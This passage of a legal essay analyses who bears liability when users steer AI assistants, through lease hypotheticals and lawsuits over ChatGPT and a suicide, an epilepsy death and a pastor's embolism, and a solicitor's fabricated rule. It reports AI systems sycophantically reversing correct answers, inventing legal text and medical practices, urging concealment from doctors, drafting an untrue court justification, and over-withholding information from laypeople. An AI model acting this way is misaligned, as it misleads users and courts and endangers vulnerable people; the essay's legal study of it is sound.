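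Kahana had earlier called for refusals that no user could override. He still wants them, but not at the second stage, because people who cannot afford a lawyer may have no other legal help. He proposes two triggers. The first applies when the system is about to recommend an individual step or produce a document for signing or filing. The system then asks for missing facts, separates what the user asserts from what the record shows, and sets out the counterarguments. The second applies when a fact raises the stakes, such as a deadline, possible criminal charges, a final judgment or an existing lawyer. The system then stops and refers the user to a lawyer.

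The first trigger would serve the tenant well. The assistant would ask whether she owed anything before drafting her notice to the landlord. That question would protect her in variant D, and in variant C the assistant would have to point out that her arrears count against her. The second trigger is harder to defend as a product feature. Break clauses have deadlines, as do most legal problems people ask about, so an assistant built this way would turn away many of the users whom Kahana wants to keep helping.

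### What providers can say in reply

Providers have a serious argument that users should bear these losses. Users choose what to ask and what to leave out. An assistant that accepts a correction, adopts the user's framing or argues their side on request is doing what people pay for, and a useful concession looks much like a sycophantic one. If a tenant says that the assistant has misread clause 12, it should look again and sometimes agree with her.

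American companies may also claim protection under Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which shields an online service from liability for information that comes from somebody else. If the user steered the assessment, the company can argue that the user helped to create it. But the statute treats anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating information as its source, and the company's model generated the words. Gringras thinks the statute almost certainly does not cover AI output. He notes that Ron Wyden and Chris Cox, who co-wrote it, said so in 2023, and that Character Technologies did not raise the defence in Garcia.

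Free speech is a less settled defence. Concern for it was one reason the publisher of the mushroom book won. In Garcia, Conway declined, at that early stage, to hold that a chatbot's output is speech. A rule that punished a company because its system endorsed an unpopular opinion would deserve suspicion. Liability for reversing an answer without a new reason is easier to justify, because it applies whatever the opinion is.

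The strongest practical objection is that companies that fear liability will make their systems say less. In Gringras's study, six leading models held back information from laypeople that they gave to apparent physicians. He argues that companies train this caution into their models to avoid liability for wrong answers, and so become liable to the people they falsely reassure. He relies on section 323 of the Second Restatement, under which someone who starts to help another person must do so with reasonable care. The study's evidence of withholding is stronger than its evidence of the companies' motive, which Gringras largely infers.

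Section 323 is also limited to physical harm. The provider of a medical chatbot that withholds a warning may therefore be liable, but a tenant who loses her shop after an assistant declines to discuss break clauses has no matching claim. On questions about money, the fear of being sued gives providers a reason only to stay silent, which most hurts users who cannot pay $500 for a lawyer.

### Who can prevent the loss more cheaply?

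The law professor Guido Calabresi proposed in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) that a loss should fall on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply. As a hypothetical example of how this might apply to sycophancy, suppose 10,000 tenants a year press an AI assistant about their leases, and 100 of them lose $100,000 each because it wrongly agrees with them. Hiring a lawyer would cost each tenant $500 and catch every error. The developer could prevent 80 of the 100 errors by spending $1 million on retraining and testing.

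| Precaution | Cost of precaution | Remaining losses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | $10 million | $10 million |
| Every tenant sees a lawyer | $5 million | $0 | $5 million |
| The developer improves the assistant | $1 million | $2 million | $3 million |
| Both | $6 million | $0 | $6 million |

On these figures, the developer should make the improvement and the tenants should not pay for lawyers, because the improvement reduces each tenant's risk to one in 500. The developer has the advantage because it pays once to protect everyone. It would lose that advantage if few people asked about leases or if the improvement prevented only a handful of errors.

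The result also changes if the tenants have a cheaper precaution than hiring a lawyer. A tenant can call the landlord's agent for almost nothing, but she will do so only if she has a reason to. In variant C she has one, because she has seen the assistant contradict itself. In variant B she has none, and only the provider knows that her hopes may have changed the answer. In variant D only she knows about the arrears, but the operator of a website that specialises in leases knows that arrears matter and can have the site ask about them in one extra sentence. A court that followed Calabresi would therefore reach different results in different variants, and might put the loss on the operator of a specialised website but not on the provider of a general assistant.

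Ramakrishnan reaches a compatible position by a different argument. He defends ordinary negligence as the main rule for developers and opposes general strict liability, under which they would pay for harm however careful they had been, because AI systems bring large benefits for which developers are not paid. A developer that must pay whenever someone misuses information about safe doses of a common medicine will make its model say too little. If it pays only when giving the answer was unjustified, its interests stay closer to the public's.

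He sees two gaps in negligence law. One is that claimants may find it expensive to prove what a developer did wrong. He would let a jury infer carelessness from a clear malfunction, much as courts already do when an accident would be very unlikely without carelessness. His examples are extreme, such as a chatbot that endorses a psychotic user's delusions, and he would not extend the rule to a plausible but mistaken diagnosis. A misread lease looks more like the mistaken diagnosis. Variant C is a better candidate for the rule because the transcript shows the assistant dropping a correct answer although no fact had changed.

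The other gap is pure economic loss. Ramakrishnan proposes a duty to take care not to release systems that behave in ways that would be fraud or another serious wrong if a person did the same. He would require the victim's reliance to be reasonable, and he considers a wider duty a harder question. The proposal would not cover an assistant that simply misunderstands a lease, but it might cover one that gives in to the tenant and falsely tells them that it has reread the clause and found an exception.

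He also warns that any form of liability discourages companies from looking for problems, because their test results become evidence against them. If a developer measures sycophancy and publishes the scores, claimants' lawyers can use them in court. Under negligence law the developer can at least cite the same tests as proof of care, but Ramakrishnan thinks no liability rule removes the problem. He wants regulators or independent experts to check models before anyone is hurt.

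### Europe's new rules

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, expressly treats software, including AI systems, as a product. It applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, while the 1985 directive continues to cover older ones. A manufacturer is liable without proof of carelessness if its product lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect, and the court must take reasonably foreseeable use into account. When technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the court can presume a defect that the claimant has shown to be likely.

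Evidence that the user steered the system would help both the injured person and the manufacturer. Users foreseeably press for the answers they want, which helps show that an assistant that agrees too easily is defective. But a court may also reduce or eliminate the manufacturer's liability if the injured person's own fault contributed to the damage. The manufacturer cannot use its terms of use to limit or exclude liability to the injured person, because the directive overrides such terms.

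None of this helps the tenant, because the directive does not cover pure economic loss. It compensates people for death and injury, including medically recognised psychological harm, for damage to property unless they use it only for work, and for the loss of private data. Britain's Consumer Protection Act 1987 does not help her either, since it covers only injury and damage to private property. The directive would matter to a user who objected to a chatbot's sensible advice about her medicine until it told her that she could stop taking it.

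Even she would have to overcome a 2021 ruling by the Court of Justice of the European Union, which held that a newspaper containing harmful health advice was not a defective product. In 2016 the Austrian newspaper *Kronen Zeitung* printed a herbalist's remedy for rheumatic pain that told readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours instead of two to five minutes. A reader who followed the advice suffered a toxic skin reaction and sued the publisher, Krone. The court reasoned that the advice was a service, separate from the printed paper, and concerned neither the paper's presentation nor its use.

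Krone concerned the old directive and a physical object, but its reasoning may still apply. The preamble to the new directive states that information is not a product and that the rules should not apply to the content of digital files such as e-books. A developer will argue that a wrong answer on a screen is information, just as the horseradish recipe was. The claimant's best reply is that a chatbot's whole function is to produce answers, whereas nobody buys a newspaper as a machine for producing advice. On this argument, software that changes its answers to suit the user works badly, whatever it says. The Court of Justice has not decided the point, and Conway left the same question open when she separated the app from the ideas within it.

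### Two proposals in Washington

The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would settle part of the question for the United States by classifying AI systems as products and creating a federal right to sue their developers. Ramakrishnan still lists it as a proposal in 2026, and it will lapse when the present Congress ends on 3 January 2027 unless both houses pass it first. Claimants would no longer have to argue that software is a product, but judges would still have to decide when agreeing with a user amounts to a defect.

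The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces the federal ban on deceptive business practices, published a proposed policy statement in July 2026. Under the proposal, a company may be deceiving consumers if, without telling them, it directs a model's output toward objectives other than the ones they asked for. The Commission was mainly worried about state laws that, in its view, press developers to alter accurate answers, and it did not mention sycophancy. Kahana argues that the same reasoning could apply to sycophancy, because a user who asks about her lawyer's letter has not asked the system to keep her talking, and a company that secretly trained it to do so might be deceiving her. He accepts that the Commission would still have to prove a misleading statement or omission that mattered to a reasonable consumer.

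The statement was still a proposal when Kahana wrote, and even a final version would only explain how the Commission reads the existing law. The tenant could not sue under that law, because only the Commission can enforce it. She might be able to use the statement in state court, since many states have their own laws against deceptive practices, and several of those laws direct judges to give weight to the Commission's interpretations.

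## What changes when the user is ill, young or in crisis?

The tenant with the lease is a healthy adult, and each argument for cutting her damages assumes that she could have looked after herself. That assumption is weaker in the most publicised chatbot lawsuits, which concern a sixteen-year-old who died by suicide, a woman who stopped taking her epilepsy medicine and a pastor too dizzy to leave his recliner. All three suffered bodily harm, so the courts' wariness about purely financial loss does not apply. The remaining defence is that the user caused the harm, which judges have already considered in cases about roads, hospitals and police cells.

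### How much care the law expects of a child

An American jury measures a child's conduct against that of a reasonably careful child of the same age, intelligence and experience. Under the Restatement (Third) of Torts, children younger than five cannot be negligent. A child who does something dangerous that normally only adults do, such as driving a car, has to meet the adult standard. A provider would struggle to argue that using a homework assistant is such an activity.

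British judges reach similar results case by case. In Gough v Thorne (1966), a lorry driver stopped and waved a thirteen-year-old girl across a road, and a car overtaking the lorry hit her. The trial judge cut her damages by a third because she had not looked past the lorry. The Court of Appeal restored them because an ordinary thirteen-year-old would trust the signal. In Jackson v Murray (2015), another thirteen-year-old stepped out from behind a school minibus into the path of a car that was going too fast for the conditions. The trial judge put 90% of the blame on her, the first appeal court 70%, and the UK Supreme Court 50%, by three votes to two. Those figures would give a family little guidance on whether to settle.

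The test matters for steering because it depends on what a child of that age would understand. Adults in Cheng and colleagues' experiments mistook agreeable answers for objective ones, so a jury could hardly expect a sixteen-year-old to realize that a chatbot was echoing him. But the jury also considers the child's experience, and a provider may argue that a teenager who has used a chatbot every day for months understands how it behaves better than his parents do.

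### Illness

The law makes less allowance for mentally ill adults than for children. Courts generally ignore a defendant's mental illness when deciding whether he was careless. In Dunnage v Randall (2015), a man with schizophrenia injured his nephew during a psychotic episode, and the English Court of Appeal held him to the ordinary standard of care because his illness had not entirely removed his control over his actions. The usual justification is that an innocent victim should not lose compensation because the person who hurt him was unwell.

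That justification is much weaker when the ill person is the one claiming compensation, so many American courts are more lenient toward claimants. In Cowan v. Doering (1988), a psychiatric patient had injured herself in hospital. The New Jersey Supreme Court held that juries should judge such a patient by the care she was capable of taking. In her case it went further and refused to let the staff blame her at all, because they knew she might harm herself and their job was to prevent it.

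If the claimant has a physical illness, the jury compares her with a reasonably careful person who has the same condition, which can help or hurt her claim. Someone who has lived with epilepsy for twenty years may be less able to protect herself during a seizure, but she probably knows more than most people about what her medicine is for.

### When a person causes their own death

A defendant is not liable for a loss if a later event breaks the chain of causation, meaning that the law treats that event as the real cause. Older American decisions usually treated suicide as such an event because it was the person's own free act. Courts now recognise exceptions, including when the defendant's wrong produced a mental state in which the person could not resist the impulse, and when the defendant had a duty to prevent the suicide, as a psychiatric hospital does.

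The House of Lords considered such a duty in Reeves v Commissioner of Police of the Metropolis (1999). London police knew that a prisoner, Martin Lynch, was a suicide risk, and they carelessly left him an opportunity to kill himself. A doctor had found no sign of mental illness, so the police argued that Lynch's deliberate act, not their carelessness, had caused his death. The judges replied that a duty to guard against an act would be worthless if the act itself ended the defendant's liability. They nevertheless halved the damages because Lynch shared responsibility for his death, which the New Jersey court would not have done.

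In Corr v IBC Vehicles (2008), a machine struck a factory worker on the head, he became severely depressed, and he took his own life almost six years later. The House of Lords held his employer liable for the death as well as the injury, because the depression came from the accident and had impaired his ability to make a reasoned judgment. It did not reduce the damages, although Lord Scott would have reduced them by 20%.

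The police owed Lynch a duty because they had locked him up, and IBC owed Corr one because it employed him. It is less clear whether someone who only talks to a suicidal person owes a duty, but the main California precedent favours the defendant. In Nally v. Grace Community Church (1988), the parents of a 24-year-old sued the pastors who had counselled him before his suicide. The California Supreme Court held that counsellors who are not therapists have no duty to refer a suicidal person to professional help. It feared that a wider duty would discourage people from seeking help.

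OpenAI can argue that a chatbot is less like a psychiatrist than a pastor is. But the Nally parents complained mainly about what the pastors had failed to do, whereas the families now suing allege that the product encouraged self-destructive thoughts. A person with no duty to rescue a stranger can still be liable for making the stranger's danger worse. The lawyer Rinkerman (2026) recounts in *Allegedly Injurious Chatbot Output In Civil And Criminal Contexts* that in the Garcia case against Character.AI, Judge Conway held that the mother had alleged enough to support a duty of care. Rinkerman lists a provider's duty to identify likely misuse among the core questions the chatbot cases raise.

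### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine, a Californian high school student, died by suicide in April 2025, aged 16. His parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, that August. According to Courthouse News, they allege that over several months ChatGPT went from being their son's homework assistant to being a "suicide coach". They say it was "functioning exactly as designed" because it validated whatever he expressed, including his most harmful thoughts. They also allege that it told him he did not owe his family his survival and discouraged him from letting them see the signs. No court has yet decided whether these allegations are true.

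The parents' *First Amended Complaint* contains claims for defective design, failure to warn, negligence and wrongful death, but none for negligent misstatement. The parents therefore do not have to prove that Adam reasonably relied on any particular statement. His own conduct is relevant to causation, misuse and comparative fault.

OpenAI filed its answer in November 2025. Carrier Management, an insurance trade publication, reports that the company called the death a tragedy and denied causing it. OpenAI said Adam had told ChatGPT that he had recurring suicidal thoughts for several years before he first used it. It also said that ChatGPT had directed him more than 100 times to crisis resources and trusted people, and that he had described telling people close to him, who ignored him.

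In its answer, OpenAI also blames the way Adam Raine used ChatGPT. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Court Filing Cites Adam Raine's ChatGPT Rule Violations*, which draws on reports by NBC News and Bloomberg, quotes a plea of "misuse, unauthorized use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use". OpenAI pointed to its terms, which prohibit use by minors without a parent's permission, use for suicide or self-harm, and bypassing its safety measures. The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, replied that the company was blaming Adam for using ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act".

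The figure of 100 referrals supports both sides. It is evidence that OpenAI had built a safeguard that often worked. It also suggests that the software kept detecting danger, so the danger is hard to call unforeseeable. In Reeves, the police lost because they knew about the risk. The count leaves out what ChatGPT wrote in the rest of the conversation. If a user receives a helpline number and then a message agreeing that his life is pointless, a jury has to consider the two together.

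A defendant cannot escape liability just because its victim was unusually vulnerable, so Adam's earlier suicidal thoughts are not a defense in themselves. The defendant can still try to show that he would have died anyway, and a long history of risk is relevant to that. The family has the stronger argument if the chat logs show his plans becoming firmer as the conversations went on, but a history that began years before the first message is likely to make a jury hesitate.

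A suicidal message does not fit neatly into the idea of steering. A good assistant ignores the tenant's hope for a yes, but a teenager's despair is the most important fact in the conversation. It may push the system toward agreeing with him, but it should change the answer in the opposite direction. The complaint in Raine is that ChatGPT agreed with Adam's despair when it should have treated it as a symptom. If that is right, OpenAI gains little by showing that Adam's words produced the replies, because the safeguard was meant to recognise such words.

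### Where the case stands

In February 2026 Judge Stephen Murphy granted a petition to coordinate Raine with eleven other suits (Superior Court of California, *Order Re*, 2026). The plaintiffs in seven of the cases had requested coordination, and OpenAI supported them. The Raines and First County Bank, the plaintiff in another of the suits, opposed it. Murphy also halted all the cases, including the Raines', which had been filed first, until a coordinating trial judge took over, and barred further challenges to the pleadings in the meantime.

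By 1 December 2026 the group had grown to 33 suits before Judge Ethan Schulman, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). OpenAI argues that ChatGPT is a service, so product liability law does not apply. Press coverage has focused on that dispute, and it remains unclear how the court will treat the misuse defence. If Schulman accepts OpenAI's view, the product claims will fail, the product misuse defence will no longer apply, and the users' conduct will matter only to negligence.

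The newest case in the group shows how far the two sides may differ over who influenced whom. Charbel Habib, a Lebanese engineer, alleges that after his fifteen-year-old son mentioned reading a book about Marcus Aurelius, ChatGPT took on the role of a philosophy mentor and introduced dark existential ideas the boy had not asked for, which would mean the system steered the user.

### Misuse as a complete defence or a percentage

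In California, misuse is a complete defence to a product claim only if it was "so highly extraordinary" that the manufacturer could not reasonably have foreseen it and the jury should treat it as the sole cause of the harm. Careless use that the manufacturer could have foreseen only reduces the damages by the user's percentage of fault. The state's Supreme Court extended comparative fault to strict product liability in Daly v. General Motors (1978). The family of a driver who was thrown from his car had sued GM, which argued that he was drunk and not wearing a seat belt.

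Suppose a jury values a family's loss at $1 million. The family recovers nothing if the jury finds that the misuse was unforeseeable, but $600,000 if it finds that the misuse was foreseeable and puts 40% of the fault on the user. OpenAI's plea of unforeseeable misuse is in tension with its own conduct. A company that writes a rule against using its product for self-harm, and trains the product to give out helpline details, has foreseen that some users will be suicidal.

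Foreseeability, however, depends on the kind of harm. In a federal case over a murder and suicide, Judge Richard Seeborg refused to wait for the coordinated state cases. According to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted*, he reasoned that a failure-to-warn claim depends on the specific risks the defendant knew about, and that the risk of self-harm may differ from the risk to others. OpenAI could therefore have a serious argument that it could not have foreseen one user's crime, even if it could have foreseen another user's death.

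Even if the misuse defence fails, a bereaved family in California could collect much less than its full damages, because the state's joint and several liability covers only financial losses. For distress and loss of companionship, which make up most of the damages when a child dies, a defendant pays only its own share. If a jury put 30% of the fault on the user, 20% on other people who had ignored his pleas and 50% on the company, the family would collect half of those damages from the company. OpenAI has said that people ignored Adam's cries for help. If a jury assigned those people part of the fault, OpenAI could pay less even if nobody proved that Adam was to blame.

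### Can the terms of use decide who was at fault?

Breaking a safety statute can establish that a person was negligent, because a legislature has set the standard. A company has no such authority over its customers, so its rules are evidence of what the user knew about a danger. The strength of that evidence depends on whether the user had read the rule and whether breaking it led to the harm.

OpenAI's rule about parental permission is weak evidence on both counts. Teenagers rarely read terms, and every later message could have been the same even if Adam's parents had ticked a box. Adam's heirs may also be able to cancel the contract, because California lets a minor cancel most contracts and, if the minor dies, lets his heirs cancel them.

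The ban on using ChatGPT for self-harm has a different flaw: it is circular, because a user breaks it by being in the state the safeguards are meant to protect him from. A hospital could not avoid liability under Cowan v. Doering by posting a notice that forbids patients to hurt themselves.

OpenAI's best argument rests on the rule against getting round safety measures. Someone who deliberately defeats a protection knows that it is there and has some idea why. A jury might reasonably assign a healthy adult who did this a large share of the fault. It would have to judge a distressed sixteen-year-old's act by his age, and might also think that a safeguard he could get past was weak. The question would then be whether the developer's tests had already shown the same weakness.

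Some states give manufacturers' instructions more weight. In Campbell Hausfeld v. Johnson (2018), a cutting disc broke and badly injured a man using a power tool. He had ignored the maker's instructions about the disc and eye protection, and the Indiana Supreme Court held that his misuse was a complete defence. OpenAI might cite the decision outside California. But the man could have finished the job safely by following the instructions. A term of use that forbids a suicidal person to discuss suicide gives that person no safe way to use the product, unless its reply provides one.

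The same argument arises over medical advice. When another family sued over a fatal overdose, OpenAI replied that ChatGPT "is not a substitute for medical or mental health care", according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Overdose Suit Targeting ChatGPT Drug Advice*. That position is fair up to a point, but it is harder to use as a misuse defence because in January 2026 the company launched ChatGPT Health, a service built for health questions. A company that invites health questions cannot easily call asking them improper, though it can still argue that acting on the reply without seeing a doctor was careless.

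### Bowen Wan

The parents of Bowen Wan sued OpenAI in California on 27 October 2026. Wan, a Chinese software engineer at Amazon in Seattle, had had epilepsy since her youth and died of a seizure in February 2026, aged 31. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* reports her parents' allegation that ChatGPT practised medicine without a licence by designing a schedule for coming off the anti-seizure medicine that was keeping her alive. EconoTimes' *Parents Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Helped Daughter Stop Epilepsy Drug* (2026) notes that no court has tested the claim that stopping the medicine contributed to her death.

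*Woman Dies After ChatGPT Coached Her to Decrease Dose of Medication* (Dupré, 2026) gives the fullest account of the messages, drawing on the complaint and the *New York Times*. Wan's medicines had worked less well since about 2021, and she was having seizures almost daily. She went on disability leave and rarely left home. By 2025 she was exchanging more than 1,500 messages a week with ChatGPT, in Chinese, and told it she saw it as a friend. She used it to draft messages asking her doctor for a lower dose of an antidepressant. She also asked whether "we" could reduce the dose without telling the doctor. ChatGPT replied that she absolutely could, and that some doctors tolerated and even tacitly permitted this kind of "self-initiated dosage adjustment", especially in patients as sensitive as her. Several medical professionals told the newspaper they had never heard the term.

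OpenAI could rely heavily on that exchange. Wan herself wanted to take less medicine and, in this message, raised the idea of hiding this from her doctor. Her question was leading, much like Dela Torre's question about gaslighting. She could have asked her doctor, and a reasonable person with long experience of epilepsy knows that stopping the medicine is dangerous. OpenAI might add that Wan was already having frequent seizures while taking it, so she might have died anyway.

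Her parents could reply that, like the tenant in variant B, she was not at fault for saying what she hoped for. ChatGPT's answer gives them a stronger argument. Wan asked for permission, but ChatGPT, without being asked, described a medical practice it appears to have invented and assured her that doctors condone it. She had no obvious way of knowing whether this was true. As in variant C, a specific but invented reason makes the user's reliance easier to defend. If ChatGPT was planning changes to her epilepsy medicine, she also had not hidden the decisive fact, as the tenant does in variant D.

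The secrecy is the hardest part for both sides. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Sued By Parents Of Amazon Engineer With Epilepsy Who Died* reports an allegation that the chatbot advised Wan to hide her medication changes from her doctors. If so, it kept the mistake from the people most likely to correct it, and OpenAI could not fairly blame her for failing to seek a second opinion. But the quoted question, in which Wan herself proposed not telling the doctor, seems to concern the antidepressant. A jury would need to know who first suggested stopping the epilepsy medicine and who first suggested concealing that. Because she wrote in Chinese, it would also have to judge from a translation how hard she was pushing.

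On the reported facts, a jury could reasonably assign Wan some fault for concealment and very little for wanting a lower dose. Any share would depend on her state of mind. She was isolated, and Dupré reports that Amazon laid her off in late 2025, so she urgently needed a new job to stay in the country. These circumstances do not prove that she could not judge the risk, but a court that measures claimants by their actual capacity would hear evidence about them.

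In a similar case, David Rosenthal, a 39-year-old from Washington state, says ChatGPT helped him choose medicines and reassured him when he decided to ignore his doctor, according to CBS News' *ChatGPT gave a man unlicensed medical advice, leading to mental health crisis*. He seems to have made that decision before ChatGPT reassured him, which makes it harder to prove that the reassurance caused anything.

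### The pastor who stayed in his recliner

Scott Winters, the Florida pastor, sued OpenAI in San Francisco on 22 July 2026. The allegations that follow come from Tech Justice Law's *Winters Complaint* (2026), written by his lawyers.

Winters, who is 55, had spent two years seeing doctors who largely dismissed his symptoms before one diagnosed a bowel condition and chronic prostatitis. He began using ChatGPT in June 2024, at first for general questions. When he asked about numbness in his thigh that October, it advised him to consult a healthcare provider. His lawyers have charted such disclaimers against his use of ChatGPT and say they faded as he relied on it more.

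In June 2025 a dizzy spell forced him to abandon a sermon. Paramedics examined him and said he seemed stable. ChatGPT then diagnosed a disorder of the nervous system, told him he was right to stay in his recliner and framed his recovery in religious language. On 13 July he suffered a massive pulmonary embolism, a blockage of the lungs by blood clots. His doctors attributed it to lack of movement and thought smaller clots might have caused the earlier dizziness.

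That medical evidence gives him two ways to prove causation. If the clots formed because he sat still for weeks, the advice to stay reclined helped cause them. If he already had clots in June, he may have missed the chance of early treatment because of the advice. OpenAI could answer the second argument by pointing out that the trained paramedics who examined him in person did not send him to hospital.

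The chat logs would make Winters an unusual example of a user who steered the system. He gave ChatGPT months of details about his illness and his faith, asked it to confirm a diagnosis it had already made, and proposed withdrawing from other people, which it praised. But he also pushed toward the correct answer. He questioned its contradictory advice on medicines, admitted that he was afraid, and asked why he should not go to hospital. Unlike the tenant in variant C, who wears down a right answer, Winters, on his own account, challenged a wrong one, and ChatGPT stuck to it. His words did not produce the error in any way that should count as fault.

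The same messages hurt him on another point, because they show that he had doubts. He told ChatGPT that people in his church thought he was crazy for not going to hospital. His wife is a registered nurse, and a doctor noted that the nervous disorder was "self-diagnosed from the internet". OpenAI will say that a reasonable man with that much advice available would have gone to hospital. His lawyers will say that ChatGPT answered each doubt as it arose, telling him that church members did not understand his condition and that fear was not always the voice of God. A jury could accept both arguments and divide the loss.

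CBS News' *ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed a Florida man, lawsuit against OpenAI claims* reports that OpenAI says the chatbot is not meant to replace medical professionals.

The outcome may depend on which state's law applies. Winters now lives in Florida, but his most recent church was in North Carolina. If he fell ill there, OpenAI could ask the Californian court to apply North Carolina law, which still bars careless claimants from recovering anything. He would do better under Florida's 51% bar, and best under California's pure comparative fault.

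## Who pays when a professional's steered assessment harms others?

When a doctor, solicitor or valuer steers an AI system, the loss usually falls on someone else, such as a patient or client. That person took no part in the conversation, so a court can't reduce their damages because of the professional's steering.

Suppose a man arrives at a hospital with a sudden, severe headache. The doctor suspects migraine and types "Confirm that this is migraine" into the hospital's AI assistant. It agrees, the doctor sends the man home, and a brain bleed leaves him disabled. Here the user who steered the system is the defendant. The hospital will normally pay for its employee's carelessness, and it will want the assistant's vendor to share the cost.

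### What a competent professional would have done

Professionals must use the skill and care of a competent member of their profession. Legal Futures' *The evolving standard* sets out the two English decisions that define this standard. Under Bolam (1957), a professional is not negligent if a responsible body of colleagues accepts the practice as proper. Under Bolitho (1998), their opinion must also withstand logical analysis. In the United States, a jury chooses between the experts each side hired, whereas German judges rely mostly on court-appointed experts.

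The UKJT applies the same standard to AI. Enyo Law lists four ways in which it thinks a professional could be negligent:

- using AI inappropriately, for example on a task that needs a physical examination
- using an unsuitable model, such as a general chatbot where the hospital has a tested clinical tool
- failing to investigate the system properly before relying on it, which the UKJT considers most important when the product is new or the provider untested
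- failing to test the system or check its output

The UKJT also warns that a professional can be negligent for not using AI. Browne Jacobson's *Why professionals who ignore AI risk a negligence claim* gives its three examples, which are a radiologist who doesn't use an affordable and extremely effective system for finding tumours, an auditor who doesn't use AI when there are too many transactions for any human to review, and a solicitor who never suggests an AI tool for searching a large number of documents. The standard of care will rise as the tools improve. A doctor may therefore have to consult an AI assistant and still be at fault for trusting it.

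Etkin and Joralemon (2026), in *Who bears liability when AI gives bad prescribing advice*, argue that American malpractice law may also require clinicians to ask patients about any prescribing advice they got from AI. Such a duty would cover patients like Bowen Wan, who allegedly changed her doses with ChatGPT's help.

### Why a leading prompt counts against the professional

No court appears to have held that a leading prompt is negligent in itself, but a patient's lawyer has a good argument that it is evidence of carelessness. A second opinion is useful only if it might contradict the first. The doctor made a contradiction less likely by naming the diagnosis and asking the system to confirm it, then treated its agreement as support.

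The tenant could say she had no reason to know this, but a professional has less excuse. According to Legal Futures' *Lawyers "could be negligent" for failing to use AI*, the UKJT thinks oversight may require a professional to "identify and address the risk of errors and/or biases" in a system. Sycophancy is one such bias. Professional bodies have also begun to warn about how prompts are worded. In *Avoiding Sanctions in the Gen AI Era*, a New York State Bar Association article, Rovini (2026) lists imprecise or confusing prompts among the causes of false output.

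A leading prompt also weakens the doctor's best defence. In *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026), the law firm Clyde & Co interprets the statement for medical cases and describes a clinician who was reasonable to use AI but received a wrong answer. The clinician will argue that there was no breach of duty, and the patient may have to pursue the company behind the tool. That defence might succeed for a doctor who typed in all the findings and asked what could explain them, but probably not for one who asked the tool to confirm migraine.

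The doctor can reasonably reply that clinicians normally work from a provisional diagnosis and often record one in referral forms and notes. A prompt can also name the diagnosis and still be a good question, such as asking what would count against migraine. The prompt matters less if the doctor took other precautions, such as ordering a scan. A court should therefore look at everything the doctor did, and treat the prompt's wording as one sign of whether they were still open to another diagnosis.

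As with the tenant, the AI's wrong answer may have made no difference if the doctor had already decided to send the patient home. The patient could still win by showing that no competent doctor would have done so, but that claim would be about the diagnosis and have little to do with AI. Clyde & Co points out that it may be hard to reproduce the answer the tool would have given if used properly.

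The firm advises clinicians to record why they used a chatbot, what prompt they gave it, how they applied the output to the patient and why they agreed with it. Such notes help protect a careful doctor, but they are also evidence against a careless one. Leaving out the prompt would not help a careless doctor much, because the hospital or the vendor may still have the log.

### The solicitor who asked "what about 12.37?"

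The English High Court received a full log of this kind in May 2026. The judgment in *Anthony Malcolm Cork & Anor v Mark Smith* (Mullen, 2026) concerns a routine application to transfer an insolvency practitioner's cases to someone else. The law firm Pinsent Masons had also asked the court to release the outgoing practitioner from liability, and on 20 March the court asked what power it had to do so in liquidations.

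A junior solicitor put the question to an AI tool that the firm was piloting. The tool first relied on Rule 12.39 of the insolvency rules, which is about inspecting court files. The solicitor asked, "what about 12.37?", the rule under which the firm had made the application. The tool replied, "You are right to raise Rule 12.37", and wrongly said that Rule 12.37(5) gives an express power of release. When the solicitor asked for the exact words, the tool invented them, then advised checking the official text before relying on it.

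Nobody checked, because the senior associate, who had once looked for such a power without success, assumed that her colleague had found it, and the partner approved the letter without knowing that AI was involved. On the afternoon the letter went out, the tool repeated its warning several times. When the junior solicitor asked where the quotation came from, the tool's reply attributed it to the solicitor's own message. Mullen noted that the tool had originally made up the text.

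The judge looked up the rule, found that the quoted words did not exist and asked for an explanation. This time the junior solicitor pasted in all of Rule 12.37, and the tool correctly answered that the quoted wording was not there and that the honest course was to admit it. The solicitor did not want to apologise and asked the tool to "build in why we referenced this provision". It replied "Good point" and wrote a justification that, on the evidence before Mullen, was untrue. A version of it went to the court, with an apology the senior associate had asked for.

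The question about Rule 12.37 was fair, and Mullen did not criticise it. It shows that a professional can steer a system by mentioning a plausible source, without wanting any particular falsehood. The later requests resemble variant C, because the user already had the right answer and kept asking until the tool gave a more comfortable one. Mullen thought the exchange might be read as an attempt to create a cover story, but might equally show a serious lack of care. The judge made no final findings because the junior solicitor gave no evidence.

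Mullen publicly admonished the firm and the two senior lawyers but did not pursue contempt proceedings. The firm had already referred itself to the solicitors' regulator and agreed to pay its former clients' extra costs. In *AI in practice*, a commentary for the Scottish accountants' body ICAS, Menzies (2026) attributes the problem to how the lawyers used the AI rather than to the technology itself.

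### Blaming the tool in court

The judgment follows R (Ayinde) v Haringey (2025), in which Dame Victoria Sharp held that lawyers must check AI research against authoritative sources. She compared this to the duty of a lawyer who relies on a trainee's work, which implies that blaming the AI for a fabrication is no better an excuse than blaming a trainee.

American judges have taken a similar approach. In February 2026, Julie Robinson, a federal judge in Kansas, considered a brief that cited legal authorities ChatGPT had invented. Only one lawyer had used the chatbot, and the others did not know. According to Law360's *4 Attys Sanctioned Over AI Hallucinations In Legal Brief*, she held that everyone who signed the brief had a duty to check it and could not delegate that duty. Reuters' *Kansas judge fines attorneys over AI-generated court brief* (2026) reports fines of $1,000 to $5,000.

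Some professionals say they never meant to use AI. Gatehouse Chambers' *AI hallucinations and professional liability* describes an immigration adviser who first denied using it, then accepted that a fictitious case might have come from Google's AI-assisted search. An adviser in that position has not deliberately asked a leading question, but anyone who runs an ordinary search for a case that supports the client is already asking for one side of the argument.

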